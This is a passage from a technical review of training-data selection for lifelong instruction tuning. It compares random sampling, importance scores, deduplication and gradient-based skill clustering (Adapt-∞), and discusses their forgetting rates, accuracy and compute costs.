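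Maharana and colleagues also tested their own score, image grounding, which is the perplexity of the text without the image divided by its perplexity with the image. The score is high when the image helps the model predict the answer.

### Removing near-duplicates and sampling from clusters

Other methods compare examples with each other. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) removes examples that mean nearly the same thing, as "What is the capital of France?" and "Name France's capital city" might. It turns each example into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and compares examples only within each cluster, which greatly reduces the number of comparisons. When a group of examples is more similar than a chosen threshold, it keeps only the one farthest from the cluster's center.

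SemDeDup works well on repetitive data. In a web collection of 440 million images, Abbas and colleagues found one cluster with about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. Removing half the collection lowered accuracy on a standard image test by less than half a point. Density-based pruning, a later variant, bases the amount removed from each cluster on the cluster's complexity.

COINCIDE aims for coverage of many combinations of concept and skill, such as reading text on street signs. Lee, Li and Hwang (2024), in *Concept-skill Transferability-based Data Selection for Large Vision-Language Models*, group examples into about 10,000 clusters using the internal activity of a small model. The share of the training set that comes from cluster i is

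$$P_i\propto\exp\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau D_i}\right)$$

S_i is the cluster's average similarity to other clusters, D_i is its density, and τ controls how uneven the shares are. Similarity is a proxy for transferability, which is how much training on one cluster helps with others. Similarity and transferability had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.72 in tests on pairs of clusters. Dense clusters get fewer places because their examples are probably redundant. For example, if τ is 1 and two clusters both have a similarity of 0.5 but have densities of 0.25 and 0.5, the first gets 73% of their combined places and the second gets 27%.

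### The image-and-text comparison

The evidence comes from LLaVA 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, because the LLaMA3-8B experiment didn't test any of these methods. An initial dataset of 665,000 examples was followed by five more datasets in turn: M3IT, MiniGPT4, MANTIS, LAMM and VisionFLAN. The tests included questions about images, Chinese captions, locating objects and text-only exam questions. Relative gain compares a method's scores with the best scores from sequential tuning.

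| Method | Training data per step | Relative gain | Forgetting rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential tuning | New dataset in full | 68.0% | 26.0% | 32.0 |
| Replay | New dataset, 10% of old ones | 89.5% | 6.6% | 43.4 |
| Multi-task training | All datasets, one run | 92.5% | Not applicable | 46.1 |
| Random selection | 25,000 | 95.3% | 2.1% | 47.2 |
| Image grounding | 25,000 | 92.3% | 5.6% | 45.6 |
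| Perplexity | 25,000 | 91.4% | 9.6% | 45.2 |
| EL2N | 25,000 | 82.4% | 12.2% | 43.9 |
| Entropy | 25,000 | 79.6% | 15.1% | 41.6 |
| COINCIDE | 25,000 | 89.5% | 3.9% | 44.7 |
| Density-based pruning | 25,000 | 78.1% | 5.1% | 39.6 |
| SemDeDup | 25,000 | 76.4% | 6.4% | 38.5 |

Random selection has the best result in every column. Ranking the other methods by forgetting rate alone would put some of them in the wrong order. For example, SemDeDup has a lower forgetting rate than perplexity, but its accuracy is almost 7 points lower, so the model probably learned less in the first place.

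Maharana and colleagues tested one order of datasets and reported no repeated runs. Chance could explain the 1.1-point lead over multi-task training, but it is unlikely to explain why EL2N and entropy had about six or seven times the forgetting rate of random selection.

Ranking can also fail without a stream. When Lee and colleagues trained once on 20% of LLaVA's initial dataset, a random sample reached 95.8% of the full dataset's performance, while EL2N reached 92.0%, perplexity 91.6% and SemDeDup 92.6%. COINCIDE reached 97.4%, better than random selection, which it did not beat in the stream. Budget size may be one reason for the difference. Their 20% was about 133,000 examples, or 13 for each of 10,000 clusters, whereas 25,000 examples allow only two or three.

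### How a ranking drops a task

In this made-up pool of 10,000 examples, the developer can train on 1,000. Each task's scores are spread evenly over the range shown.

| Task | Examples | Scores | In the top 1,000 | In the middle 1,000 | In a random 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing stories | 3,000 | 2 to 4 | 1,000 | 0 | About 300 |
| Answering questions | 6,950 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 1,000 | About 695 |
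| Translating Twi | 50 | 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | About 5 |

The stories score highly because a story can continue in many ways, which makes each next word hard to predict. Their high scores don't mean that the model needs more practice with stories than with questions. Yet the top of the ranking consists entirely of stories, and choosing from the middle only changes which task dominates the selection. The score may be a reasonable guide to which stories are hardest but still be useless for comparing stories with questions.

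Random selection includes all three tasks here, but it could miss the rare one with a smaller budget. With 100 examples instead of 1,000, there would be a 60% chance of selecting no Twi. Something similar may have happened to LLaVA's conversational ability. Only the initial dataset contained conversations, and in a sample conversation after the last step, the model trained on random samples gave shorter and mostly inaccurate answers, though this is a single example rather than a measured score.

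Maharana and colleagues attribute the poor results of the importance scores to this kind of imbalance. In M3IT, choosing examples with high EL2N scores favors captions over questions that require outside knowledge. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in LLaVA's initial dataset, where taking 20% from any part of the EL2N range would leave out many kinds of task. But Maharana and colleagues don't report how many examples of each task the methods selected in the stream, so the evidence linking imbalance to forgetting is indirect.

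The imbalance between tasks could also change from step to step. If a task drops out of the training set, the model may get worse at it, which raises the perplexity and EL2N scores of the task's examples and could get them selected again at the next step. Skills would then fall and recover repeatedly, which would raise the stepwise forgetting rate more than it would lower final accuracy. That would fit the results for EL2N, which had nearly twice the forgetting rate of replay but slightly higher final accuracy.

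Poor coverage can also occur within a task. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) found that choosing the most important examples covers the data poorly when the budget is small, and that selecting for better coverage can beat random sampling. Mislabeled examples are another possible cause. Paul and colleagues got better accuracy when they left out a small number of the highest-scoring images. But SuRe succeeded by choosing high-loss examples with an equal quota for each task, which suggests that much of the problem comes from comparing scores between tasks.

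### Why did 25,000 random examples beat millions?

Random selection used far less data than replay, but in most rounds a much larger share of its data came from earlier datasets. The table shows this share for each training set, assuming that replay added 10% of every earlier dataset.

| New dataset | Size | Old share with replay | Old share with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3IT | 2.1 million | 3% | 24% |
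| MiniGPT4 | 3,000 | 99% | 99.9% |
| MANTIS | 666,000 | 29% | 81% |
| LAMM | 250,000 | 58% | 93% |
| VisionFLAN | 191,000 | 66% | 95% |

For M3IT, which contains no object-location tasks, the share of old examples was about eight times as large under random selection as under replay. In that round, the model trained on over 30 new examples for every old one under replay, compared with about three under random selection.

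The amount of training also differed. Over these five rounds, replay used about 4.5 million examples and random selection used 125,000. Less training may have changed the model less. That can't fully explain random selection's success, because EL2N and entropy used the same number of examples and still caused a lot of forgetting. But training on few examples and choosing a representative sample may both be necessary.

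Better balance in the last training set can't explain random selection's lead over multi-task training, since a random sample has roughly the same proportions as the pool. The starting point might explain it, because LLaVA 1.5 had already trained on the whole initial dataset, which covers most of the tested skills. If we count that training, the initial dataset supplied about 87% of all the examples the random-selection model saw, but only 17% of the multi-task pool. Random selection may have scored well mainly because it left a good model almost unchanged.

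Redundant or low-quality data could also have made training on everything less effective. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the amount of training, the share of old data and the order of the data all changed together. As with LLaMA3-8B, sequential tuning on 25,000 examples per step would help separate them. Replay with the same total budget and share of old data would show whether pruning the new dataset helps further.

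### Does ranking also fail with text alone?

Ranking by loss can fail badly on mixed instruction data. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of about a million from 16 sources. Their cross-entropy rule keeps the examples with the highest total loss, which favors long responses. They also applied the rule separately within clusters of similar examples. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, math, code, knowledge and instruction following.

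| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five random samples | 57.0 to 59.3 | 51.6 to 54.0 |
| Highest cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| Highest cross-entropy within clusters | 57.2 | 52.5 |
| Longest examples within clusters | 58.2 | 56.2 |
| Whole collection | 59.7 | 57.2 |

Choosing examples within clusters recovered most of the drop in performance, although the results were still slightly below the average random sample. On Qwen2, nearly all of the drop was in grade-school math. The math score was 55.0 with the highest cross-entropy examples, 81.1 when the same rule was applied within clusters, and 82 to 83 with random samples. We would expect this if the overall ranking had left out most of the math examples. Length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since choosing the longest examples within clusters gave Llama 3 its best result for 10,000 examples.

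The cross-entropy rule did much better on WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. It beat all five random samples on Qwen2 and fell within their range on Llama 3. Scores may be easier to compare when the data comes from one source. Clustering doesn't always help, though, as Xia and colleagues found that it slightly worsened the results of one of the other ranking rules on Qwen2.

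Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with larger budgets in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selecting 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million to tune Llama 2 7B. One rule they tested, IFD, divides the model's loss on a response with the instruction by its loss without it. A high ratio means that the instruction helps little. Another rule, RDS+, chooses examples whose internal representations resemble those of sample test questions, selecting for each test in turn.

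| Selection rule | Average of seven tests | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | SQuAD (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 33.9 | 81.5 |
| Random, equal amounts from each source | 47.5 | 43.2 | 87.9 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 5.6 | 80.3 |
| Middle perplexity | 41.3 | 20.7 | 86.2 |
| Highest IFD | 35.7 | 57.4 | 17.0 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 45.6 | 89.0 |

IFD had the best AlpacaEval score in this table and by far the worst reading score, a clear sign of an unbalanced training set. Ivison and colleagues found that perplexity and IFD each favored one source, either conversations from ShareGPT or conventional tasks from FLAN. They write that perplexity favored ShareGPT, but their explanation of the AlpacaEval scores makes sense only if IFD did.

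In a separate test with 10,000 examples for each task, the average score for highest-perplexity selection fell from 34.2 to 30.4 when the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million. Random selection barely changed, from 40.9 to 40.7. The same could happen in lifelong tuning, where the pool keeps growing.

Balancing the sources raised the average for random selection by 3 points without scoring any examples, but it had almost no effect when Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and a newer pool. In that comparison, the two random methods scored 74.6 and 74.7, and RDS+ scored 76.1. RDS+ also has an advantage over random selection because it chooses examples using questions like those in the tests. With questions from a different benchmark instead, RDS+ did almost as well on Llama 2, at 50.4, but its Llama 3.1 average fell to 67.3.

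The most direct evidence that differences in score scale unbalance the selected data comes from Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*. They studied LESS, which ranks examples by influence, an estimate, made by comparing gradients, of how much training on each example would help with a sample test question. Influence scores were much higher for MMLU than for most other tests, so LESS chose too many examples that seemed useful for MMLU. With 10% of the data, LESS averaged 44.4, compared with 44.9 for random selection, and didn't even improve the MMLU score.

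Their solution, BIDS, first puts the scores for each test question on the same scale:

$$A_{ij}^{\text{norm}}=\frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A_ij is the influence of training example i on test question j, and μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of all the influence scores for that question. Suppose scores for an MMLU question average 0.0010 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and scores for a coding question average 0.00010 with a standard deviation of 0.00002. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns an MMLU score of 0.0011 into 1 and a coding score of 0.00014 into 2, so the coding score ranks higher even though it was originally about eight times smaller.

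BIDS then adds examples one at a time, favoring those that help with the questions that the examples chosen so far help least. On Llama 3 8B, choosing examples by their highest raw score gave an average of 45.0. Rescaling the scores raised it to 45.6, and also adding examples one at a time raised it to 46.0. These gains are small, but Dai and colleagues found that both steps improved results at nearly every budget and on a second model.

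They also found that an earlier form of RDS did worse than random selection, mainly because it favored coding. RDS+ differs in several ways, but picking examples for each test in turn prevents one test from accounting for most of the selection. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that taking turns, combined with gradient-based representations, often worked best on average when few examples were selected. The advantage shrank as more were selected, and no method was best in every case.

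Recent results show that careful selection can beat both random selection and training on everything. *H-MSAE* (2026) chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tülu 3, an open instruction collection, by combining quality scores with broad coverage of concepts. Models trained on them outperformed those trained on random samples or the full collection at all three scales tested. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models tuned on a selected tenth of a dataset beat the full-data models on nearly every test. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) found that selection's advantage over full-data training was largest when the collection was noisier. These results make it more plausible that redundant or noisy data held back multi-task training in the LLaVA experiment.

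### The cost of scoring

Methods that train on the same number of examples can use different amounts of compute. In the LLaVA experiment, training on random samples took 21 hours on eight GPUs. Scoring every example in the pool added 48 hours for perplexity, EL2N or entropy, and COINCIDE took 72.5 hours in total. In the time any of these methods took to score and train, a developer could have trained on more than three times as many random examples.

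*Chasing Random* (2024) found that selecting instruction data often takes more compute than tuning on the full dataset and does not consistently improve results. Selection can be worthwhile in larger training runs. Ivison and colleagues estimate that RDS+ reaches that point at about 326,000 selected examples, more than ten times the number used for each step in the LLaVA and LLaMA3-8B experiments.

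## How does selection balanced across skills work, and which parts matter?

Selection balanced across skills sorts the pool into groups of examples that train the model in similar ways, then takes about the same number from each group. Maharana and colleagues' method, Adapt-∞, forms these groups by gradient. In their image-and-text experiment, its forgetting rate was 0.9%, compared with 2.1% for random selection. The advantage disappeared when they grouped examples by meaning instead, and shrank when they used a single importance score. They didn't test random draws from the same groups, or random selection with the same total computing time.

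### Grouping examples by gradient

When a new dataset arrives, Adapt-∞ adds it to the pool and computes a gradient for every example, old and new, using the current model. Examples with similar gradients push the weights in similar directions. The model changes between datasets, so the method recomputes the gradients whenever a new one arrives.

The standard version uses only the gradient for one middle layer, which is still a very long list of numbers. A random projection, which multiplies the list by a matrix of random numbers, shortens it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between examples.

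The next step is k-means, an algorithm that places k centers among the examples, assigns each example to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats. It tries to minimize

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert g_i-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

where g_i is the shortened gradient of example i and μ_c is the center of cluster c. Maharana and colleagues tried values of k from 5 to 50 and used W to choose among them. W normally keeps falling as k grows, so people who use this measure usually look for the point where more clusters stop helping much.

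Clustering examples by their gradients groups them by skill without task labels. Maharana and colleagues found that gradients reflect the skill an example exercises, while the outputs of the model's hidden layers, which can also be clustered without labels, mainly reflect its subject. Counting dogs and counting cars, for example, have different subjects but require the same skill.

### Choosing a score within each cluster

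Adapt-∞ then decides which examples to take from each cluster. It has four importance scores to choose from: perplexity, entropy, EL2N and image grounding. For each cluster, it uses the score that spreads the examples out most. It discards the top and bottom 5% of examples, divides the remaining range of each score into 50 bins, and calculates

$$H_n=-\sum_{b}p_{n,b}\log p_{n,b}$$

where p_{n,b} is the share of the cluster's examples whose score n falls in bin b. H_n is also an entropy, but of the scores in a cluster, not of the model's prediction for one example. It is zero if every example falls in the same bin and reaches ln 50, or 3.9, if they fill all 50 bins evenly.

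The method divides the training budget evenly among the clusters. If a cluster has too few examples to use its share, the method divides the unused part among the others. Within a cluster, the method draws the same number of examples at random from each bin, so the sample includes easy, medium and hard ones. This way of sampling comes from *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection*.

A wide spread doesn't make a score useful. If a developer added a fifth score that was a random number between 0 and 1, it would fill the bins almost evenly and be chosen in nearly every cluster. Sampling across its range would then be the same as sampling at random within the cluster.

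### One selection step in a small pool

This made-up pool has 1,000 examples in three clusters, and the budget is 180.

| Cluster | Examples | Left after trimming | Adapt-∞ takes | Random selection takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions | 760 | 684 | 72 | About 137 |
| Questions about images | 200 | 180 | 72 | About 36 |
| Chinese captions | 40 | 36 | 36 | About 7 |

An even split gives each cluster 60 places. The Chinese cluster has only 36 usable examples, so its 24 spare places go to the other two, 12 each.

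The method chooses the 72 questions by comparing how each score distributes questions across bins. The following counts are a hypothetical example with only two of the scores and four bins instead of 50.

| Score | Lowest bin | Second | Third | Highest bin | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 126 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0.94 |
| EL2N | 72 | 54 | 36 | 18 | 1.28 |

EL2N has the wider spread, so the method uses it and takes 18 questions from each bin. This selects every question in the highest bin but only a quarter of those in the lowest.

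The Chinese captions get this protection only because k-means put them in their own cluster. A small group adds little to W, so k-means may merge it with a larger one. If it merged the two kinds of caption, the combined cluster of 800 would get 90 places, and only about 4 or 5 would go to Chinese captions, fewer than under random selection.

### Permanent deletion in LITE-Adapt-∞

The full method computes gradients for a pool that keeps growing. LITE-Adapt-∞ limits the pool's size by permanently deleting examples after each training step. Within each cluster, it measures the cosine similarity between examples and deletes those most similar to others. It uses hidden-layer outputs for this comparison because two examples are redundant when they mean nearly the same thing. It deletes the most examples from the largest clusters, aiming to leave all clusters the same size.

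With a limit of 400, the toy pool would shrink to 180 English captions, 180 questions and all 40 Chinese captions. Chinese captions would rise from 4% to 10% of the pool before the next dataset arrived.

The main LITE run limited the pool to 100,000 examples, four times the training budget. Adding M3IT to LLaVA's initial dataset brought the pool to about 2.8 million examples, so LITE had to delete more than 96% of them to meet the limit. This goes well beyond removing near-duplicates. The remaining pool resembles a replay buffer with a similar quota for each skill cluster.

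### Results on images and text

The table compares both versions with random selection on LLaVA 1.5, using the same stream and tests as before.

| Method | Examples per step | Relative gain | Forgetting rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 25,000 | 95.3% | 2.1% | 47.2 |
| LITE-Adapt-∞ | 25,000 | 99.7% | 1.3% | 49.6 |
| Adapt-∞ | 25,000 | 102.3% | 0.9% | 50.5 |
| Adapt-∞ | 50,000 | 107.2% | 0.2% | 51.7 |
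| Adapt-∞ | 100,000 | 109.7% | 0.4% | 52.5 |

As with LLaMA3-8B, random selection provides most of the improvement over sequential tuning. It accounts for 95% of the full method's reduction in forgetting and 82% of its gain in accuracy. Balancing matters more for accuracy, where it adds 3.3 points, than for forgetting, which was already low with random selection.

Doubling the budget from 25,000 to 50,000 raised the relative gain by 4.9 points, and doubling it again added 2.5. The comparison has no random samples of 50,000 or 100,000, so it doesn't show whether careful selection becomes more or less valuable as the budget grows. The small rise in forgetting from 0.2% to 0.4% could easily be chance.

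Text-only exam questions had the largest relative gains under nearly every selection method, although none of the datasets contained similar questions. Questions that require outside knowledge had the next largest. Chinese captioning was the hardest skill to learn and keep, even though it is rare and balancing should help rare skills most. Only M3IT included training data for it, and Maharana and colleagues suggest that it may also depend on a different part of the model's vocabulary.

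Conversation is a more encouraging example. Maharana and colleagues report that Adapt-∞ put conversations in their own cluster and kept selecting them. In the one sample conversation, the model trained with Adapt-∞ could still discuss the picture, while the model trained on random samples did badly.

### Which parts of the method matter?

Maharana and colleagues changed one part of Adapt-∞ at a time, keeping the budget at 25,000.

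| Version | Relative gain | Forgetting rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 102.3% | 0.9% | 50.5 |
| EL2N as the only score | 97.4% | 1.5% | 49.1 |
| Image grounding as the only score | 96.3% | 2.7% | 48.8 |
| Gradients from the last layer | 101.5% | 1.3% | 50.1 |
| Gradients from all layers | 98.9% | 2.5% | 49.1 |
| Gradients from the first layer | 97.2% | 1.8% | 47.9 |
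| Hidden-layer outputs from all layers | 96.5% | 4.3% | 47.4 |
| Density-based budgets | 101.7% | 0.5% | 49.5 |

Clustering by hidden-layer outputs removed almost all the advantage over random selection. Accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than with random samples, and forgetting was twice as high. So dividing the budget evenly among clusters isn't enough if the clusters don't correspond to skills.

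The gap between 0.9% and 4.3% overstates the difference between gradients and hidden-layer outputs, because the first figure comes from one middle layer and the second from all layers. With all layers in both cases, forgetting was 2.5% for gradients and 4.3% for outputs, so about half of the gap comes from the choice of layer. If the researchers chose the middle layer because it did best on these same tests, the standard result also looks slightly better than it should against random selection, which has no such setting to tune.

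Using several scores instead of EL2N alone also raised accuracy by 1.4 points and relative gain by 4.9. Clustering made a bigger difference. Accuracy rose from 43.9 to 49.1 and forgetting fell from 12.2% to 1.5% when EL2N was applied within clusters instead of to the whole pool. Some of that improvement may come from sampling across the range of scores, if the whole-pool method took only the highest.

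The ablations don't include a version that draws examples at random within each gradient cluster, which would show how much the scores contribute beyond balancing across skills. With image grounding as the only score, forgetting was 2.7%, slightly worse than with plain random selection, so a poorly chosen score may be worse than none.

The evidence for giving every cluster an equal budget is weak. Density-based budgets, which depend on how tightly packed each cluster's examples are, lowered forgetting from 0.9% to 0.5% but also lowered accuracy by a point. With only one run of each version, neither is clearly better.

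Within clusters and at the same budget, selecting with all four scores beats selecting with image grounding alone by 6.0 points. The gap is 17.4 points in an appendix table, but that table appears to compare different budgets and different methods. It lists relative gains of 109.7% with all four scores, 106.9% without image grounding and 92.3% with image grounding alone. The four-score result matches the 100,000-example run in every column, while the image-grounding result matches the earlier baseline that ranked the whole pool of examples by image grounding and took 25,000.

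### What the computing time could buy

The full method took more than five times as many total hours as random selection on eight A100 GPUs, over all training steps with 25,000 examples per step.

| Method | Scoring and gradients | Clustering | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| LITE-Adapt-∞ | 34 | 1.4 | 21 | 56.4 |
| Adapt-∞ | 92 | 3.5 | 21 | 116.5 |

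Most of the extra time goes into rescoring old data. If Adapt-∞ rescored the whole pool at each of the five later steps, it computed about 16.5 million gradients. LITE would need about 4.3 million if it first shrank the pool after M3IT. Nearly two thirds of those would come from the M3IT step, since deleting old examples can't reduce the time it takes to score a huge new dataset.

Maharana and colleagues also tried two kinds of gradient that take less compute. Gradients from TinyLLaVA, a smaller model, gave an accuracy of 48.1 with 2.9% forgetting. Zero-order gradients, which are estimated without the backward pass that normally computes gradients, gave an accuracy of 48.5 with 1.5% forgetting. Both had higher accuracy than random selection, but TinyLLaVA's gradients led to more forgetting.

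At the reported training speed, random selection could train on about 67,000 examples per step in LITE's total time and 139,000 in the full method's. The paper doesn't test either amount. If random selection gained as much from extra data as Adapt-∞ did, its accuracy would reach roughly 48.7 and 49.4, about a point below each method. This is only a guess, and more data doesn't always help. Multi-task training on all the data scored 46.1.

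The reported times may also understate how much more data random selection could use. Training on 125,000 examples in 21 hours is about 6,000 examples per hour. Even if Adapt-∞ computed only one gradient for each of the 3.9 million examples in the pool, it processed 42,000 examples per hour. Training uses the same kind of forward and backward passes as computing these gradients, so such a large difference is surprising. The model may have trained on each example several times, or the 21 hours may include other work.

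Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted both kinds of cost in language-model tuning. They required a method to satisfy

$$C_{\text{train}}(S)+\sum_{x\in D}C_{\text{score}}(x)\le K$$

where S is the selected subset, D is the whole pool and K is the compute budget. Scoring applies to every example in D, so its cost doesn't fall when the subset gets smaller. Computing a gradient costs about three forward passes, roughly as much as training on the example once.

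One study trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, choosing data for one target test at a time. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, choosing data with a small embedding model or by the words it shared with the target test gave better results for the same compute than using perplexity or gradients. Gradient selection became worthwhile when the model being trained was about ten times as large as the one choosing the data, and could also be worthwhile when about 20 target tasks shared one set of gradients. Adapt-∞ can't easily share gradients between steps, because it recomputes them as the model changes.

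### Skill clusters for text

Without images, Adapt-∞ loses one of its four scores. The closest text equivalent is IFD, which is high when the instruction does little to help the model predict the response. Ranking by IFD worked badly on mixed text data, but Adapt-∞ would sample across the full range of IFD scores instead of taking the highest. The appendix result without the image grounding score also suggests that the method can work with the other three.

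The LLaMA3-8B experiment tested only LITE, which again beat random selection. Without ablations, it can't show whether gradients are better than hidden-layer outputs for text, and other studies of text selection disagree. When Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests from a pool of 200,000, their method based on hidden-layer outputs, RDS+, averaged 46.4, compared with 44.2 for the gradient-based LESS.

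Nayak and colleagues separated the effect of the representation from that of the selection rule. They sorted examples into ten groups by their distance from sample test questions, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. Distances between gradients reliably predicted the model's loss on the sample questions, while distances between hidden-layer outputs or sentence embeddings didn't. Yet the closest examples by sentence embedding gave better scores than the closest by gradient on four of five tests. Both studies looked for data that resembled a target rather than dividing a pool into skills, so neither shows which representation makes better clusters.

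Clustering text instructions by their gradients predates Adapt-∞. In *TAGCOS* (2024), Zhang, Qin and colleagues selected 5% of a collection from such clusters and reported results close to those of training on the full collection. *R&B* (2025) also regroups training data and uses gradients to balance the mixture.

Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *GradientSpace*, found almost no correlation between how similar two text examples are in meaning and how similar their gradients are. This supports the idea that grouping examples by meaning and by gradient produces different groups. They also argue that random projection, which Adapt-∞ uses, loses information, so they cluster the full gradients of a LoRA adapter. To avoid storing every gradient, they estimate the number of clusters and the initial centers from a sample, then adjust the centers as more examples arrive.

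One alternative to choosing a balanced subset is to train a separate adapter on each cluster and use a small router to pick one for each request. On math, code, finance and creative writing, this beat an earlier method that used projected gradients by an average of 4.2%. The earlier method also combined several adapters for each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection.

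A cheaper alternative approximates the gradient with a single forward pass. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning*, represent each example x by

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-1)\,h_t$$

where T is the number of tokens, h_t is the last hidden-layer output at token t, and p_t is the probability the model gives the correct token. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of size 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.2 has a weight of size 0.8. The representation therefore combines meaning with the model's errors. True gradients were more similar within the resulting clusters than between them, though the difference only just reached statistical significance.

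Their method, CluSTER, takes the same number of examples from each cluster, favoring those farthest from the center. It then weights each cluster's effect on training by its original size:

$$w_c=\frac{K\,|C_c|}{N}$$

where K is the number of clusters, |C_c| is the size of cluster c and N is the size of the whole dataset. Kim and colleagues used these weights to tune CodeLlama-7B on Magicoder with four clusters. The table gives the average score on four programming tests.

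| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 57.6 |
| Random 79% | 56.2 |
| Even shares, 79%, no weights | 55.5 |
| Even shares, 79%, with weights | 56.8 |

Selecting equal shares of data from each skill did slightly worse than random selection until the weights restored the original proportions. The differences are small, and scores on some of the tests varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. With 40% of the data, the full method scored 1.2 points higher than random selection. Selection took 0.19 hours, compared with 2.79 for LESS, but when 79% of the data was kept, this used up nearly all the time saved in training. Selection and training together took 1.11 hours, while training on the whole dataset took 1.13 hours and gave a better score.

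This was a single round of tuning on one kind of data, where keeping the original proportions makes sense. In lifelong tuning, the same weights could undo the protection for rare skills. In the toy pool, they would be 2.28 for English captions, 0.6 for questions and 0.12 for Chinese captions, so the average Chinese caption would influence training a nineteenth as much as the average English one. Adapt-∞ doesn't use such weights, so rare skills have more influence at the expense of common ones.

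## Can a choice that helps now make later learning harder?

A choice that helps now can make later learning harder, at least when developers follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that the data that gave the best results after instruction tuning often led to worse results after reinforcement learning. We have less evidence that this happens when a model is tuned on a stream of instruction datasets. Yang and colleagues argue this most directly in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, but it isn't clear that their numbers come from training a real model.

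### How a narrow selection could hurt the next stage

Suppose a developer tunes a model on math now and on code next month, and picks the math examples that raise the math score fastest. Yang and colleagues call a selection rule myopic if its immediate gain comes at the expense of later learning, earlier abilities or performance on unfamiliar data. They suggest that such rules often choose examples that push the weights in much the same direction. They measure this as the concentration of the selected set S:

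$$C(S)=\frac{\lambda_{\max}(M)}{\operatorname{tr}(M)+\epsilon},\qquad M=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}g(x)\,g(x)^{\top}$$

Here g(x) is the gradient of example x, λ_max(M) is the largest eigenvalue of M, tr(M) is the sum of all its eigenvalues, and ε prevents division by zero. C(S) is the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies along their strongest direction. For example, in a model with two weights, if three of four selected examples have the gradient (1, 0) and the fourth has (0, 1), C(S) is 0.75. It would be 1 if all four were (1, 0), and 0.5 if they were evenly split.

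The next part of the argument considers a single training step. If ḡ is the average gradient of the selected examples and η is the learning rate, the step changes the weights by −ηḡ. Near the current weights, the loss on the next stage has a gradient g_next and a curvature H, and after the step it is approximately

$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta')=L_{\text{next}}(\theta)-\eta\,\bar g\cdot g_{\text{next}}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\bar g^{\top}H\,\bar g$$

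If η is small enough, the last term is negligible, and the effect on the next stage depends only on the dot product of ḡ and g_next. Selections that help the current stage equally can therefore have different effects on the next. Suppose only the first weight matters for math, so selections with average gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) help math equally. If g_next for code is (0.2, 1) and η is 0.1, the first selection lowers the code loss by 0.02 and the second by 0.07.

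The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that narrow updates are generally worse. If g_next were (0.2, −1), the first selection would still lower the code loss by 0.02, and the second would raise it by 0.03. In an appendix, the researchers link concentration only to more variable results, with some later tasks benefiting and many gaining little.

The argument also doesn't explain forgetting. When a model has finished learning a task, its gradient on that task is close to zero. Most of the damage from a new step then comes from the last term, which the small-step assumption removes. Real training also takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way.

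### A selection rule that looks ahead

Yang and colleagues compare seven rules for selecting training data as a model learns general instructions, math, code, reasoning and safety in sequence. Each rule selects 25% of the data at each stage. "Early learning" measures how quickly the model improves at the start of the next stage, and "forgetting" is the average drop from its best earlier scores.

| Selection rule | Current score | Early learning | Forgetting | Concentration |
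|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 0.31 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 0.58 |
| Gradient-based | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 0.63 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 0.27 |
| Quality ratings | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 0.49 |
| Usefulness and diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 0.39 |
| Long-horizon rule (LHAS) | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 0.25 |

Gradient-based selection has the best current score, 4.2 points above random selection, but nearly twice the forgetting and the slowest start on the next stage. The researchers' own rule, Long-Horizon Aware Selection (LHAS), gives up one point of the current score and has the least forgetting. With the weights renamed for clarity, it scores each example x as

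$$s(x)=u(x)+\lambda_1c(x)+\lambda_2p(x)-\lambda_3a(x)$$

- **u(x)** is the example's immediate value, which combines its usefulness now with how much it differs from other examples.
- **c(x)** rewards material that earlier selections covered poorly.
- **p(x)** rewards examples that fit a small set of validation tasks standing in for future needs, such as code, factual accuracy and harmlessness.
- **a(x)** penalizes choosing the same skill cluster or gradient direction again and again.

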